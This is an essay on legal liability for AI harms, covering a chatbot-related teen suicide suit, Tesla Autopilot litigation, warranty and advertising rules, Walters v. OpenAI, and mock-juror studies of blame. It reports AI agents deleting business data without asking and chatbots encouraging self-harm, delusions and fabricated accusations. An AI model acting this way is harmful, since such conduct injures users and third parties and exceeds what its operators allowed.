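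In November 2025 OpenAI answered that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its protections. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

AB 316 does not bar this defence, because the defence concerns a person's conduct. But it faces another difficulty, since manufacturers in California must allow for foreseeable misuse, and a developer whose product is popular with teenagers can foresee that some will ignore its terms. If OpenAI's systems did flag the messages, the company also had some warning about this particular user. OpenAI's reply only listed defences, and a jury would decide how much fault, if any, lay with a distressed 16-year-old.

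A jury divided the fault between a company and a user in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

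Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers of its limits. Tesla had designed the system for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere. The plaintiffs' lawyers also relied on Musk's claims that Autopilot drove better than people do. Tesla replied that McGee alone was responsible, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

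In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. The victims' losses came to $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Both sides could find support in the percentages, because the jury found the driver mainly to blame but did not accept that his fault excused Tesla. When a car has no driver, the company cannot make even that partial excuse. California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off freeways after a series of traffic violations in November 2026, as Lansing reported in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026).

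### How a boast becomes evidence

Musk's statements mattered in the Tesla trial because product law often makes a company's description of its product part of the case. *Baxter v. Ford Motor Company* (1932) is an early example. Ford's catalogues described its windscreens as shatterproof. A pebble broke the windscreen of Samuel Baxter's new car, and a splinter of glass blinded him in one eye. The trial judge kept the catalogues out of evidence, but the Supreme Court of Washington ruled that the jury should have seen them. Baxter could not have tested the glass himself, so he had to rely on what Ford said about it.

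A claim about an AI product can help a victim in at least four ways.

| Legal rule | How the company's claim matters | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | A factual promise that forms part of a sale binds the seller, who has to pay if it is untrue, even if the seller was careful. | A developer tells a business that its agent never deletes files without asking, and the agent does. |
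| Consumer expectations | Advertising shapes how safe an ordinary buyer expects the product to be. | A company calls its chatbot safe for children, and it encourages self-harm. |
| Duty to warn | Strong promotion can weaken a warning that would otherwise have been adequate. | A manual tells drivers to watch the road, while the chief executive says the car drives better than they do. |
| Deceptive advertising | A regulator can act against a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular injury. | A developer says that it tested a model thoroughly when it did not. |

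Only fairly specific claims create a warranty. Courts treat vague praise as "puffery", which they expect reasonable buyers not to take literally. OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as "our smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" would probably count as puffery. A stated accuracy of 94 percent would be a promise a customer could check, although one wrong answer in a test of ten questions would hardly disprove it.

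The rule about warnings comes partly from medical cases. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the manufacturer of an antibiotic had warned doctors that it could cause a fatal blood disorder. The Supreme Court of California held that a jury could still find that heavy promotion had cancelled out the warnings. An AI developer may face a similar problem if it prints "can make mistakes" under every answer while advertising the product for medical questions.

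Regulators can act without an accident. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Eight state attorneys general made a related argument when they sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". This is a claim about what the company controls, so the states can test it against the company's records.

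These rules only approximate the parity principle. A company can owe money under a warranty for something it could not control, and it can escape liability for something it fully controlled but never mentioned. But the rules do make it expensive for a company to promise control in an advertisement and then deny in court that it had any.

### Why disclaimers sometimes succeed

*Walters v. OpenAI* had the opposite outcome. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The suit did not involve Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

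OpenAI pointed to its warnings that ChatGPT can give false information, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl had seen those warnings, and ChatGPT had told him in the same conversation that it could not open the link he gave it. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

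The judge also found that Walters had lost nothing, because the only reader had not believed the accusation, and that he had not shown OpenAI was at fault. Walters argued in effect that the company was negligent to release a model it knew could invent facts, but the judge thought this would amount to strict liability. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, and a general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough. Foreseeing the kind of error may therefore not be enough for liability in defamation law, although it was in *Hughes*.

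A disclaimer can help a company by changing what people reasonably believe, as it did here. It can also limit what a customer may claim under a contract, or serve as evidence that the company took care. None of these effects applies in every case. Moffatt had no reason to doubt an airline's statement about its own fares. Benavides and Angulo had bought nothing from Tesla and agreed to nothing, so the company's instructions to drivers could reduce its share of the fault but not take away their right to sue.

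Disclaimers work best when they are specific and reach people at the moment they need them. A user learns much more from "I cannot open that link" than from small print under every answer. A developer can also advertise a model's skill and warn of its errors without contradicting itself, provided the advertisement and the warning describe the same performance. An advertisement is harder to defend if it encourages people to rely on a product for exactly the purpose its terms advise against.

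### Mock jurors and the missing defendant

Even if a company never blames its AI, jurors may blame the AI themselves. An AI cannot be a defendant, so real verdicts do not show how often this happens. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (November 2026) studied the question with an online survey experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors.

Each participant judged two of four stories about accidental harm. In one, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and the text leaked. In another, an AI agent deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. The third involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and the fourth involved a harmful weight-loss plan.

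The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some rules that turn fault into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

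In the first phase, 36 percent of the participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so much more often in the stories about the leaked manuscript and the lost data than in the other two. In those two stories, the researchers had written the company as partly causing the harm. One participant assigned 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data to the AI and none to the company, saying the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another blamed the AI but thought it could only do what the company's settings allowed.

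The second phase showed where participants shifted that blame when the AI was no longer available. Three participants happened to give the same first answer about the leaked manuscript but revised it in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
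| The third's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One participant moved all of the AI's fault to the company. Another divided it among the company, the victim and the user, roughly in proportion to their earlier shares. The third moved the AI's fault to the victim and the user, along with fault taken from the company.

The researchers call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI to the victim or user. How often it happened depends on who should take on the AI's fault. If the company should absorb all of it, blame leaked in 73 percent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, including those that merely kept the other parties' shares in proportion. If keeping them in proportion is fair, blame leaked in only the 27 percent of answers that gave the victim or user more than a proportional share.

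Either kind of leakage costs victims money. Suppose the author in the table lost $100,000 and each party pays only for its share of the fault. Under the first revised answer, the company owes the author $55,000 and the user owes $35,000. Under the last, the company owes $30,000 and the user owes $45,000, leaving the author to bear the other $25,000. If the user has no money, the author receives only $30,000. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that blame can fall on the injured person as well as the user.

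To limit this, the researchers propose that careless companies and users should be jointly liable for harm done with generative AI. The author could then collect the full $75,000 from the company, which would have to recover the user's share from the user. Joint liability would not help where blame had shifted to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. The third phase gave little sign that jurors would invent some fault in a rich company so that a victim could collect. Of 258 answers from participants who had learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, only 10 crossed that threshold.

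Under AB 316, a California jury is in roughly the same position as the participants in the second phase, because the law does not transfer the AI's share of the blame to the company.

The experiment has several weaknesses. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts that had nothing to do with removing it. Real jurors also hear lawyers and argue with each other. The company in the stories was a deployer, which might not have trained the model, so the results are weak evidence of how jurors would divide fault between a deployer and a developer.

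### Blame that does not have to add up

An earlier set of experiments suggests that blaming a machine does not necessarily protect the people who made it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people in total. In one story, an AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In others, a hospital's AI classified Taylor as non-urgent, and Taylor either received medication after a long wait or died. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its user each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 6.

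Lima and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings of the AI, and sorted the explanations by hand. People who stressed the machine's part in the decision, or said it was to blame, rated the AI about 1.8 points higher than others did and blamed the developer about 0.3 points more. Those who said that a machine cannot be blamed tended to blame the developer slightly less, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants may have treated the AI and its developer as one, or held the developer responsible for the AI as a boss is for an employee.

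This is fairly weak evidence that stressing a machine's agency increases blame for its maker. The difference was small, and people who already wanted to blame everyone may have blamed the AI too. To test the cause directly, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the AI had learned its decisions without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how autonomous they thought the AI was, so the test failed.

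A second way of sorting the same explanations points in the opposite direction. A computer search sorted people by whether they had mentioned the developer or user when explaining their view of the AI. Across the three studies, people who mentioned neither blamed the AI more and the humans somewhat less. The two methods measure different things, since a person can stress the machine's role and mention its developer in the same sentence.

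Differences in method help reconcile the studies. Lima and colleagues' participants could assign as much blame as they liked to each party, while the mock jurors had to assign percentages that added up to 100. Suppose one person rates blame at 1 for the AI, 4 for the developer and 4 for the user, and another rates it at 5, 4.3 and 4. The second person blames the developer slightly more, but if the ratings were converted to shares of fault, the developer's share would fall from 44 percent to 32 percent. Jurors who blame the AI can therefore assign its developer a smaller share of fault without blaming the developer any less.

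Blaming an AI does not reliably protect its developer. Any protection in a verdict depends on who jurors reassign the AI's share of the blame to once they learn that the AI cannot pay damages.

Neither study tested how people respond when a company itself blames the AI. In both, participants read neutral descriptions and judged the AI for themselves. A jury that hears a defendant call its product uncontrollable might sympathise, or might wonder why the company released it. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects the second reaction. He warns companies that jurors may take unexpected behaviour by an AI as foreseeable evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.
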